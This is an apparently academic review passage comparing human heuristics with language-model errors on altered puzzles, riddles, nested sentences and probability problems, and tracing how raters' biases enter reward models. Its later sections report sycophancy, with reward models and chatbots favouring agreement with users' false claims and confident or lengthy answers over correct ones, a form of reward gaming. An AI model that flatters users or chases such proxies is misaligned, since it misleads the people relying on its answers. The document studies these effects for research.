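*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, which keep a puzzle's form but change its answer. In one classic, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

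Models came close to perfect scores on the original puzzles. On the variants, the reasoning model o3 scored highest, at 59.7 percent, while GPT-4o scored 29.5 percent. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed, and both missed 57. Since these are different models, extended reasoning may not explain the whole difference. In the equivalent comparison for Claude, the reasoning model scored 54.4 percent and the older, non-reasoning model scored 46.3 percent, but the older model solved 25 variants that the reasoning model missed.

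The scoring may also have been too harsh. Graders accepted only answers that meant the same as the official one, even when others were plausible. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. A model that suggested a raincoat would have been marked wrong. To reduce this problem, the researchers rewrote 43 of the open-ended variants to ask a narrower question, such as whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

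All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. For example, "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). They accepted unexpected answers that made sense.

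| | Riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People tended to fail real riddles by taking them literally, while 90.8 percent of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The models seem to default to whatever usually follows such wording in their training text, which isn't what comes easily to a person. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that this is statistically sound, since text that looks like a riddle usually is one. They reply that the models still didn't check whether this particular question needed a trick. The study tested the models only without extended reasoning.

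### Sentences with no famous original

A model that gives the old answer to an edited puzzle may be repeating a memorised answer. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, avoid this problem by using sentences that are unlikely to be in models' training data. They wrote 360 sentences with clauses nested up to six deep and asked 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences describe plausible events, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." The other half have the same grammar but give people, animals and vehicles each other's typical actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." The correct answer to what the waiter did is that he delivered mail. A model that relies on what waiters usually do is answering an easier question, about what would make sense.

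Without extended reasoning, three models answered questions of the form "What did X do?" correctly 78.8 percent of the time for plausible sentences and 51.2 percent for implausible ones. Averaged over all question types, plausibility made little difference in sentences with one or two nested clauses, but the gap grew to more than 9 percentage points with six. Kahneman and Frederick's account would predict a gap that grows with difficulty, because their first condition for substitution is that the target attribute is hard to assess. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, though, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20.4 against 14.8 percent).

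The effect of extended reasoning depended on the question and the model. On sentences with six nested clauses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning answered 80.9 percent of easy questions correctly when the sentences were plausible and 43.0 percent when they were implausible. With reasoning, the scores were nearly equal, at 94.6 and 91.9 percent. On questions of medium difficulty, the scores were nearly equal without reasoning (55.7 and 57.4 percent), but with reasoning the model did better on plausible sentences (84.1 and 71.0 percent). Reasoning also helped Gemini and DeepSeek more with plausible sentences than with implausible ones. In one reasoning trace, Gemini picked "cycled around" as the bicycle's action because it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited".

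The gap in accuracy doesn't prove that models guess from plausibility, because many of the implausible sentences are also clumsier, such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied." Madhusudan and colleagues reply, fairly, that familiar word pairings are part of what makes a sentence plausible. But a merely confused model should make all sorts of mistakes, whereas one that goes by plausibility should often say that the airplane taxied, when it was the bicycle. Counting that kind of error would give better evidence than overall accuracy does. Their human comparison can't help much either, since it used only one sentence per condition at each of four levels, with three readers for each.

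*CogBattery* (2026) counts this specific error using the Stroop test, in which the task is to name the colour a word appears in. On conflict trials, where a colour word appears in a different colour, such as "red" in blue, models answered with the word 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for people. The effect was much smaller in models with 27 billion parameters or more, so it may be mostly a weakness of small models.

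### Linda, base rates and cognitive reflection items

Early language models made some of the same errors as people. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, consistently thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT gave the right answer. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback had caused the change. They wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the second option 18 times out of 20, as did 10 of 20 people. If the model had learned anything overnight, it had learned the answer to the Linda problem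 without learning the conjunction rule.

Larger models soon did better on the published tests. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports that Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave OpenAI's models cognitive tests in 2023 and found that errors declined as the models grew, with GPT-4 more than 90 percent correct. Hagendorff's tests included cognitive reflection items, which are puzzles of the same type as the bat and ball. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models ten questions on which people hold biased beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally.

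Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models are better at identifying statistical truths, but the training data of these models may also include more text about the tests. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) sets three requirements for a new cognitive reflection item. It must have an obvious but wrong answer, have a single right answer reachable through reflection, and differ substantially from published items. The last requirement matters especially for models, because their training data may include every published item and its solution.

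Changing the wording of a published problem can help to separate memory from a heuristic, but interpreting the result depends on which words were changed. In 2024, Bowen Jiang and colleagues changed names, added celebrities and swapped in synonyms in well-known conjunction problems. According to Avena and colleagues' summary, models often succeeded because they recognised familiar wording. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer conjunction errors when meaningless strings replaced the trigger words in a modified Linda problem. These results are compatible, because a familiar name is a cue to the memorised answer, whereas the words that make Linda resemble a feminist encourage the error.

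Avena and colleagues found that by 2026 the latest commercial models no longer made the old errors on the classic tests. They then gave 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive problems to eight models, each with and without extended reasoning. Average accuracy across the sixteen configurations was 96 percent on the exercises and 59 percent on the counterintuitive problems. Reasoning helped on the latter, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 percent. The second set may simply have been harder, so a better comparison is between famous paradoxes and disguised versions with the same structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average on the disguised versions, though some of the stronger models recognized the paradoxes anyway. This comparison is also imprecise, because a new story can make a problem harder to follow.

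Their variant of the Monty Hall problem has a different answer from the original. In the original, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no car behind it, and switching to the remaining door wins two thirds of the time. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which is the prize the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the golden sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep. If they picked the car, also 1/3, he would have done so half the time. The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

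(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3,

so they should stay. Several models said to switch.

Jhang cites a 2026 study of the Linda type of error, in which GPT-5 violated the conjunction rule in 18.8 percent of its judgements and people did so in 58.5 percent of theirs. Jhang's own experiments test models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on newly written characters, such as Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher who may or may not drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. In one condition, the model judges each statement in a separate call, so it can't compare the single statement with the combined one. But its estimates vary from call to call, so a small violation may be noise, as Costello and Watts argued about people.

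Current models seem to have little trouble with base rates when the numbers are explicit. If 1 percent of cases are positive and a test detects 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the negative ones, the probability that a flagged case is positive is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3 percent. Jhang reports that models were at the ceiling on such problems in preliminary screening, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also found that two models could solve a Bayesian problem well. But a model that can do this calculation might still neglect the proportions of engineers and lawyers when it reads a vivid personality sketch, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did.

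### Recall, charitable reading or substitution

A model that answers an altered puzzle with the solution to the original may have recalled a text, or it may have treated the change as a typing error. Neither is attribute substitution in Kahneman and Frederick's sense, which requires the model to assess an easier attribute of the case it was given and report that as the answer. A model that repeats the original solution has substituted one task for another, but it may not have assessed anything.

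There is good evidence for recall. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 unpuzzles with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who change teams. All nine models they tested scored 5 to 19 points higher on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o solved 58 percent of the originals, 33 percent of the unpuzzles and 52 percent of the rewritten unpuzzles, so most of its drop on the unpuzzles seems to have come from their resemblance to famous texts. However, the procedure favoured this result, because a model did the rewriting and the researchers had it try again if it couldn't solve its own version.

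Fascendini and colleagues tested memorization directly by giving models the first 40 percent of each riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memorizing a riddle doesn't always make a model rely on it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost verbatim, yet Gemini solved 86.0 percent of the altered riddles and Claude only 34.6 percent.

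A model can also recall a type of problem instead of a particular text. In another of the unpuzzles, a man in the dark has a drawer of blue, black and red socks and wants one sock for each foot, so any two will do. The original puzzle asked how many he must take to be sure of a black pair, and the answer was 40. The model o1 answered four, which is right for a third question, how many socks guarantee a matching pair when there are three colours.

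Some errors come from reading the question charitably. One of the models that got the ants wrong wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". That is a sensible guess, because the original phrase hardly makes sense, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer defended people's answers about Linda in a similar way. But charitable reading can't explain why a model would state the altered fact and then give an answer that contradicts it. In one unpuzzle, four people with luggage must cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the total load as 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit, but then answered that they couldn't all go at once and needed five crossings. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that forbade memorised solutions and unstated "standard" interpretations. It raised the accuracy of five open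 models by only 5 to 10 points, which suggests that charitable reading causes a minority of their errors, unless the models failed to follow the instruction.

The evidence for substitution itself comes from new items, which have no famous answer for a model to recall. ChatGPT's preference for the artist who likes to read is a clear case, though an old one. The results on nested sentences are more recent, but they don't show whether the models' errors were the plausible ones.

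*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains part of how to tell these explanations apart. A model that relies on memory should keep its old answer when an edit changes the problem's meaning, and may fail when a paraphrase keeps the meaning the same. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which deletes clues from linguistics puzzles, warns that an answer contradicting the altered puzzle could come from a memorised solution or from general habits about language. It recommends three tests that would separate most cases: paraphrases, newly written puzzles and probes of what influenced the answer.

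| Test | If the model recalls a text | If it reads charitably | If it substitutes an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the altered puzzle completely | The error disappears | The error remains only if the wording still looks like a mistake | The error remains if the tempting attribute does |
| Say that the unusual wording is deliberate | The error mostly remains | The error disappears | The error mostly remains |
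| Write a new, clearly worded item with a tempting wrong answer | No particular error | No particular error | The tempting answer appears |

None of these studies ran all three tests on the same items. The evidence so far suggests that most failures on altered puzzles come from recalling a text or a type of problem, and some from charitable reading. A model that passes the first two tests could still fail the third, because rewording a famous puzzle removes the memorised answer but doesn't necessarily add a tempting one.

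## How human substitutions enter training data

A model can also learn a substituted task directly from people. If the people who write or rate its training examples answer an easier question than the one they were asked, the data will contain answers to the easier question, and a model that fits the data well will answer that question too. Human errors could therefore cause machine errors even if the two had entirely different mechanisms.

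### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

In chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the link has several steps. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the raters' choices. Finally, they tune the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its original behaviour. The chatbot that best balances the two aims gives an answer y a probability proportional to

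p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability before tuning.

These formulas show how a weak tendency in raters can become a strong one in a chatbot. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7 percent of the time. The reward model fits this with a score difference of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. If β is 0.04, tuning multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300, so a chatbot that gave both answers equally often before tuning would then give the longer one 99.7 percent of the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used this value of β and found the 55.7 percent figure in one set of human ratings, though the answers in those pairs differed in more than length. Actual training may stop far short of this calculated result, but it pushes in the same direction.

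### Writers who save effort

People also write many training examples, and a few workers often write most of a collection. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether BERT, an early language model, learns these workers' habits along with the task. Including the writer's identity with each example raised BERT's accuracy on all three collections. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. One of the other gains could easily have been chance. In two of the collections, BERT could also identify prolific writers fairly reliably from their text alone.

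The researchers then withheld all the OpenBookQA questions by five of the less prolific writers and tested the model on them. Across five such groups of writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size. To check whether those writers' questions were just harder, the researchers took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 percent of that person's examples into the training set, without making the set larger. In two of the collections, accuracy on the person's other examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the examples can't have been inherently hard. In the third collection, by far the largest, accuracy hardly changed.

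In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked specifically for heuristics, since a writer's habits may not be heuristics. They had 73 online workers write 1,225 hard multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and scored each worker on signs of low effort, such as working fast, copying from the passage, or listing the correct option first. Forty-nine of the workers also took cognitive reflection tests, and their scores correlated moderately with several of these signs.

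The workers who showed the most signs of low effort wrote questions that were easier for deliberately limited models, such as one that never received the passage. Their questions also seem to have been less useful for training. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a combined measure of low effort got 83.4 percent of the remaining questions right, compared with 86.9 percent for one trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. Accuracy was lower in this way for six of the seven measures, by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

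The effect is small and is only weak evidence about substitution. Low-effort questions more often needed only word matching, so they may teach a model less for that reason alone. Also, a worker who copies a phrase or lists the correct option first saves effort without judging one attribute in place of another, a distinction Shah and Oppenheimer insist on. Ratings are a better test because a rater has a definite question to answer.

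### Confident wording in place of accuracy

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer requests in a cautious and uncertain style or an authoritative and persuasive one. Online raters, who were told to look facts up, marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

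| Style of answer | Raters found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, which contained the most by the researchers' count. The raters' reported error rate was 57 percent of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but only 9 percent for assertive ones. The researchers, who were not neutral judges, checked about 50 or 60 answers per style, but the gap is large.

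This is close to a heuristic elicitation design. One group reported errors in the answers, and a separate group rated how assertive the answers were. The first group reported fewer errors in the answers that the second group rated as more assertive, even among answers written without a style instruction. The study improves on the Tom W. experiment in one respect, because the researchers varied the suspected heuristic attribute instead of only measuring it.

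Raters may have been going by their general impression of an answer, which assertive wording can improve. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong request, raters judged it less factual, although its facts were the same. Whether raters relied on assertiveness itself or on a general impression, they judged something easier than accuracy. Confident wording is also a poor guide to how sure a model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, found a correlation of only 0.064 between the assertiveness of a model's wording and its internal certainty.

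Overall quality ratings, the kind developers usually collect, correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to favour confident answers, and current ones do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer made the models an average of 22.6 percent less accurate at picking it over a wrong one. A reward model may reasonably score a correct answer lower for being hedged, but it should still score that answer above a wrong one stated without hedging.

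### Length and format

The human ratings that Singhal and colleagues used favoured longer answers only slightly, but the scores of a reward model trained on them correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. After the researchers tuned a language model with this reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and length accounted for 98 percent of the gain in reward.

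The researchers also tuned a model with a reward based only on length. This model beat the untuned model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a model tuned with the real reward model. However, the judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may also have favoured length.

Length bias has changed since then. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct answer that was either concise or wordy. The oldest of the five models favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The bias against length therefore probably comes more from developers than from raters. Reward models can also have other format biases, and *Debiasing Reward Models via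 Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features it tries to correct for.

Removing one cue may also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while tuning a small language model. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens as intended, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

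### Agreement in place of truth

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced it to human ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, and used the results to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

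They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, which may partly explain their lower scores. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

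The evidence for the last step, from reward model to chatbot, is mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that tuning increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. Whether they are depends on the model as well as the reward, which may explain why results vary.

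Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often right. Using three collections of human ratings, they had a language model grade how far answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

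| Users' claims | Anthropic's helpfulness ratings | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters generally do not strongly prefer agreement, and much of the preference they do have is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. The preference seems to depend a great deal on who the raters are and what they have to do.

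Current reward models still sometimes favour agreeing with a user who is clearly wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then favoured agreement in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The oldest model was the worst, but one newer model reached 58 percent.

### Model judges

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or sycophancy, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then showed 100 matched pairs for each feature to people, four reward models and three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred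 it about half the time. The reward models were close to people on sycophancy but disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

A judge's instructions can also contain the easier question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained on criteria that suppressed the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that criteria can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

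### Whether raters simply like long or courteous answers

A rater who picks the longer answer may want more detail. Raters are usually asked which answer is better or more helpful, so one who values length or courtesy and chooses accordingly has answered correctly. If there is a substitution, developers make it when they treat these preferences as judgments of what is true.

To show that raters themselves substitute, an experiment has to ask them about something other than liking, and vary the suspected cue while the right answer stays the same. Hosking and colleagues come close, because their raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers, which a preference for assertive prose doesn't justify. But their style instructions also changed how many errors the answers contained, so a cleaner experiment would use texts with known errors and change only the tone.

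Another test is to give half the raters the relevant facts before they choose. If courtesy was standing in for accuracy, it should influence them less once they know which answers are accurate. Raters who value courtesy for its own sake should still favour the courteous answer about as much when both answers are equally accurate. Researchers could also show raters that they had picked a false answer and ask whether they stand by it. Kahneman argued similarly that people who notice the discrepancy in the Tom W. problem change their answer.

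The sycophancy results are harder to interpret. The people who rated answers for Sharma and colleagues did not hold the misconceptions, so the answers were not flattering them. They also chose the false answer more often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false, as one would expect if they substituted when truth was hard to judge. But they couldn't look anything up, and a rater who believed a persuasive false argument was still judging truth, though incorrectly. For the invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, voters may sincerely have preferred a sympathetic reply to a correction.

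### Two routes in one dataset

A reward model can favour confident answers even if every label is correct, because networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract. This tendency can combine with raters' errors. For example, raters might compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other incorrect, and one is confident and the other cautious. The confident answer is correct in 600 pairs.

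| How raters choose | Labels favour the correct answer | Labels favour the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| They check every pair | 1,000 | 600 |
| They go by confidence in a random 30% of pairs | 880 | 720 |
| They go by confidence in a random 50% of pairs | 800 | 800 |

When 30 percent of the labels are based on confidence, accuracy is still the more predictive feature, and a network that could extract both equally easily would rely mainly on accuracy. But confident wording is much easier to extract, and the raters have raised its predictivity from 60 to 72 percent, so the network is more likely to use it. If more than 50 percent of the labels are based on confidence, it becomes the more predictive feature, and even a network with no bias toward easy features would learn it. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because those labels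 contain the same errors.

To separate the two routes, experts could relabel the same pairs and developers could train a second reward model on the corrected labels. Any bias that disappeared would have come from the raters, and any remaining excess reliance on confidence would have come from the network.

Singhal and colleagues did something similar for length, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the human ratings, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The labels' slight tilt towards longer answers therefore seems to have been necessary for the bias, but longer answers had won only 55.7 percent of the pairs, which hardly explains such a strong correlation. The researchers found that the reward model learned little from most pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

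In another of their collections, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. A language model had written the better and worse answers as instructed, and nobody had rated them, so human substitution can't explain the bias. The network may have relied on length because it is easy to extract, or on something that tends to accompany length, such as detail.

A reward model that faithfully copied a small human bias could show a preference rate near 100 percent in the matched pairs, so a rate that high doesn't prove that the network exaggerated the bias. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time. A model that learned exactly this preference would score jargon slightly higher and therefore pick the jargon version in every pair that was otherwise equal. To show that the network had added to the bias, researchers would need to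 compare the model's score difference with the one implied by the raters' choices, which for 54.4 percent is ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18.

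## Whether people and models share a mechanism

A reward model trained on the choices of hurried raters will repeat their errors, whatever goes on inside the raters or the network. Similar errors are therefore weak evidence of a similar cause. The argument that attribute substitution and shortcut learning are one phenomenon needs four premises:

1. People and networks both replace the target with a stand-in that correlates with it.
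2. Ease, as well as validity, determines which stand-in they use.
3. "Ease" means the same thing in both cases.
4. Neither has an effective way to correct the result.

The claim that ease means the same thing is the weakest of these.

### Stand-ins in rats, students and networks

Many learners besides people and networks use stand-ins. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to learn a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have only crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. This story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment. Geirhos and colleagues also invent a student, Bob, who learns a chapter on Hannibal by rote and does better in a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who loves history and has tried to understand it.

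Smelling paint and memorising a chapter are both ways to pass a test, but they have little else in common, so we can't identify a mechanism from the use of a stand-in alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule from 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. In their version, we shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its success. The same caution should apply to failures. A language model that makes the Linda error may be judging resemblance, or it may be continuing a familiar pattern of words.

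The word "replace" also fits the people better than the network. The question that asked people to rank Tom W.'s possible fields by probability named the target attribute, and they presumably knew that probability is not resemblance. The network that told stars from moons by position had only labels, which fitted position as well as shape. It correctly solved the task that its data specified, so position replaced shape only in the sense that the designers had intended the network to use shape.

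Networks can learn a shortcut even when the training data favour the intended rule. In one experiment on simplicity bias, the networks used the simple feature even though the complex ones were more predictive. An unspecified target therefore explains some shortcuts but not all.

People can also often see the mismatch once someone points it out, as Kahneman argued, though many people in the bat-and-ball studies still fail to see it. We can point out a mismatch to a classifier only by giving it new examples, which amounts to specifying a different task.

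### Cues that block other cues

There is good evidence that both ease and validity matter. People rely on related attributes that come to mind easily, and Hermann and colleagues showed that networks rely on an amplified feature more than its predictive power justifies. In animals, the order in which cues appear also matters. Suppose an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food. If a tone then always accompanies the light, the animal sometimes fails to associate the tone with food, although the tone predicts it equally well. Geirhos and colleagues relate this effect, called blocking, to image classifiers that depend on a single predictive pixel and ignore all other evidence.

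A simple rule, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner rule, produces blocking. Each cue has a strength V, and the animal's expectation of food is the sum of the strengths of the cues present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = η(λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if food came and 0 if it didn't, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2, twenty trials with the light alone raise its strength to 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. The expectation is then almost right. When the tone joins the light, the two cues share the remaining error of about 0.01, and the tone ends up with a strength of about 0.006. If both cues had been present from the start, each would have reached 0.5.

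This rule is the same as gradient descent on squared error in a network that only takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Gradient starvation is similar, because a feature that a network learns quickly removes most of the error that would have led it to learn other features. Animals learning cues may therefore share a mechanism with networks in training.

Blocking doesn't explain the Tom W. result. A separate group estimated the base rates when asked, so early success with resemblance had not stopped people from learning them. At most, blocking might help explain how people came to rely on resemblance.

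### Three kinds of ease

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) distinguish the number of bits needed to write a procedure down from the time, memory or effort needed to run it, a distinction they take from the information theorist Thomas Cover. A multiplication table for all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, but finding an answer takes one step. Instructions for long multiplication fit on a page, but following them takes many steps.

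When psychologists say that an attribute is easy to judge, they mostly mean that judging it takes little effort, which is what Kahneman's proposed tests of accessibility measure. By this standard, grass is no easier than shape for an ordinary image classifier, because the classifier performs the same arithmetic on every picture of a given size, whether its output depends on grass or shape.

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues is about how long a rule is when written down, which is closer to what makes a feature easy for a network but not quite the same. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, amplifying a feature greatly changed how much the networks relied on it, even though amplification barely changes the best rule. An easy feature for a network is therefore one that gradient descent learns early and strongly, which is often simple to describe but doesn't have to be.

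The distinction between the three kinds of ease matters partly because they don't always pick out the same cues. A standard image classifier labels a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues report that such networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape, which people normally go by. They were describing networks from 2020 and earlier, and changes to the training data had already reduced the preference for texture, so it is not a fixed property of networks. But a theory that one kind of ease selects the stand-in in both people and networks would have to explain why the two preferred different cues in the same pictures.

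Binz and colleagues review another case where people and networks differ. Kumar and colleagues compared tasks generated by simple abstract rules with tasks that had similar statistics but no such rules. The rule-based tasks were easier for people to learn, but the others were easier for networks, even networks trained only on the rule-based tasks. The networks became more like people when the researchers also trained them to reproduce people's verbal descriptions of the tasks. Language models train on an enormous amount of human description, so they may resemble people more than image classifiers do in which tasks they learn easily.

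How easily an impression comes to mind also depends partly on learning, because long practice makes it more accessible. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcuts to changes in spoken language, such as "plane" replacing "airplane". What is easy to say depends on the anatomy of the mouth and the language a speaker already knows, much as what is easy for a network depends on its architecture and training data. The comparison is good, but it implies that ease depends on who or what is doing the task.

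### Answering and learning

When people substitute an easier question for a harder one, they do so while answering. The same student may solve the bat-and-ball problem with nothing else to remember, but fail it while remembering a pattern of dots. An image classifier learns its shortcut during training, and afterwards it gives the same output for the same picture every time. Language models share features with both people and image classifiers.

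| | People judging Tom W. | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the stand-in takes over | While answering | During training | Training supplies it, and the wording of the prompt brings it out |
| Information about the target | The question names it, and people usually understand it | Examples and labels, which may not specify it | The prompt names it, and the model can often judge it correctly in other cases |
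| What makes the stand-in easy | Little effort or attention | Gradient descent learns it early and strongly | The same, but a reasoning model can also spend more or fewer steps on an answer |

The altered puzzles show the influence of wording most clearly. Models had learned the old solutions in training, but the familiar wording triggered them, since models did better when the same logic appeared in a new setting. A language model may also fail to detect a mismatch in its own output, as happened with the altered river-crossing puzzle.

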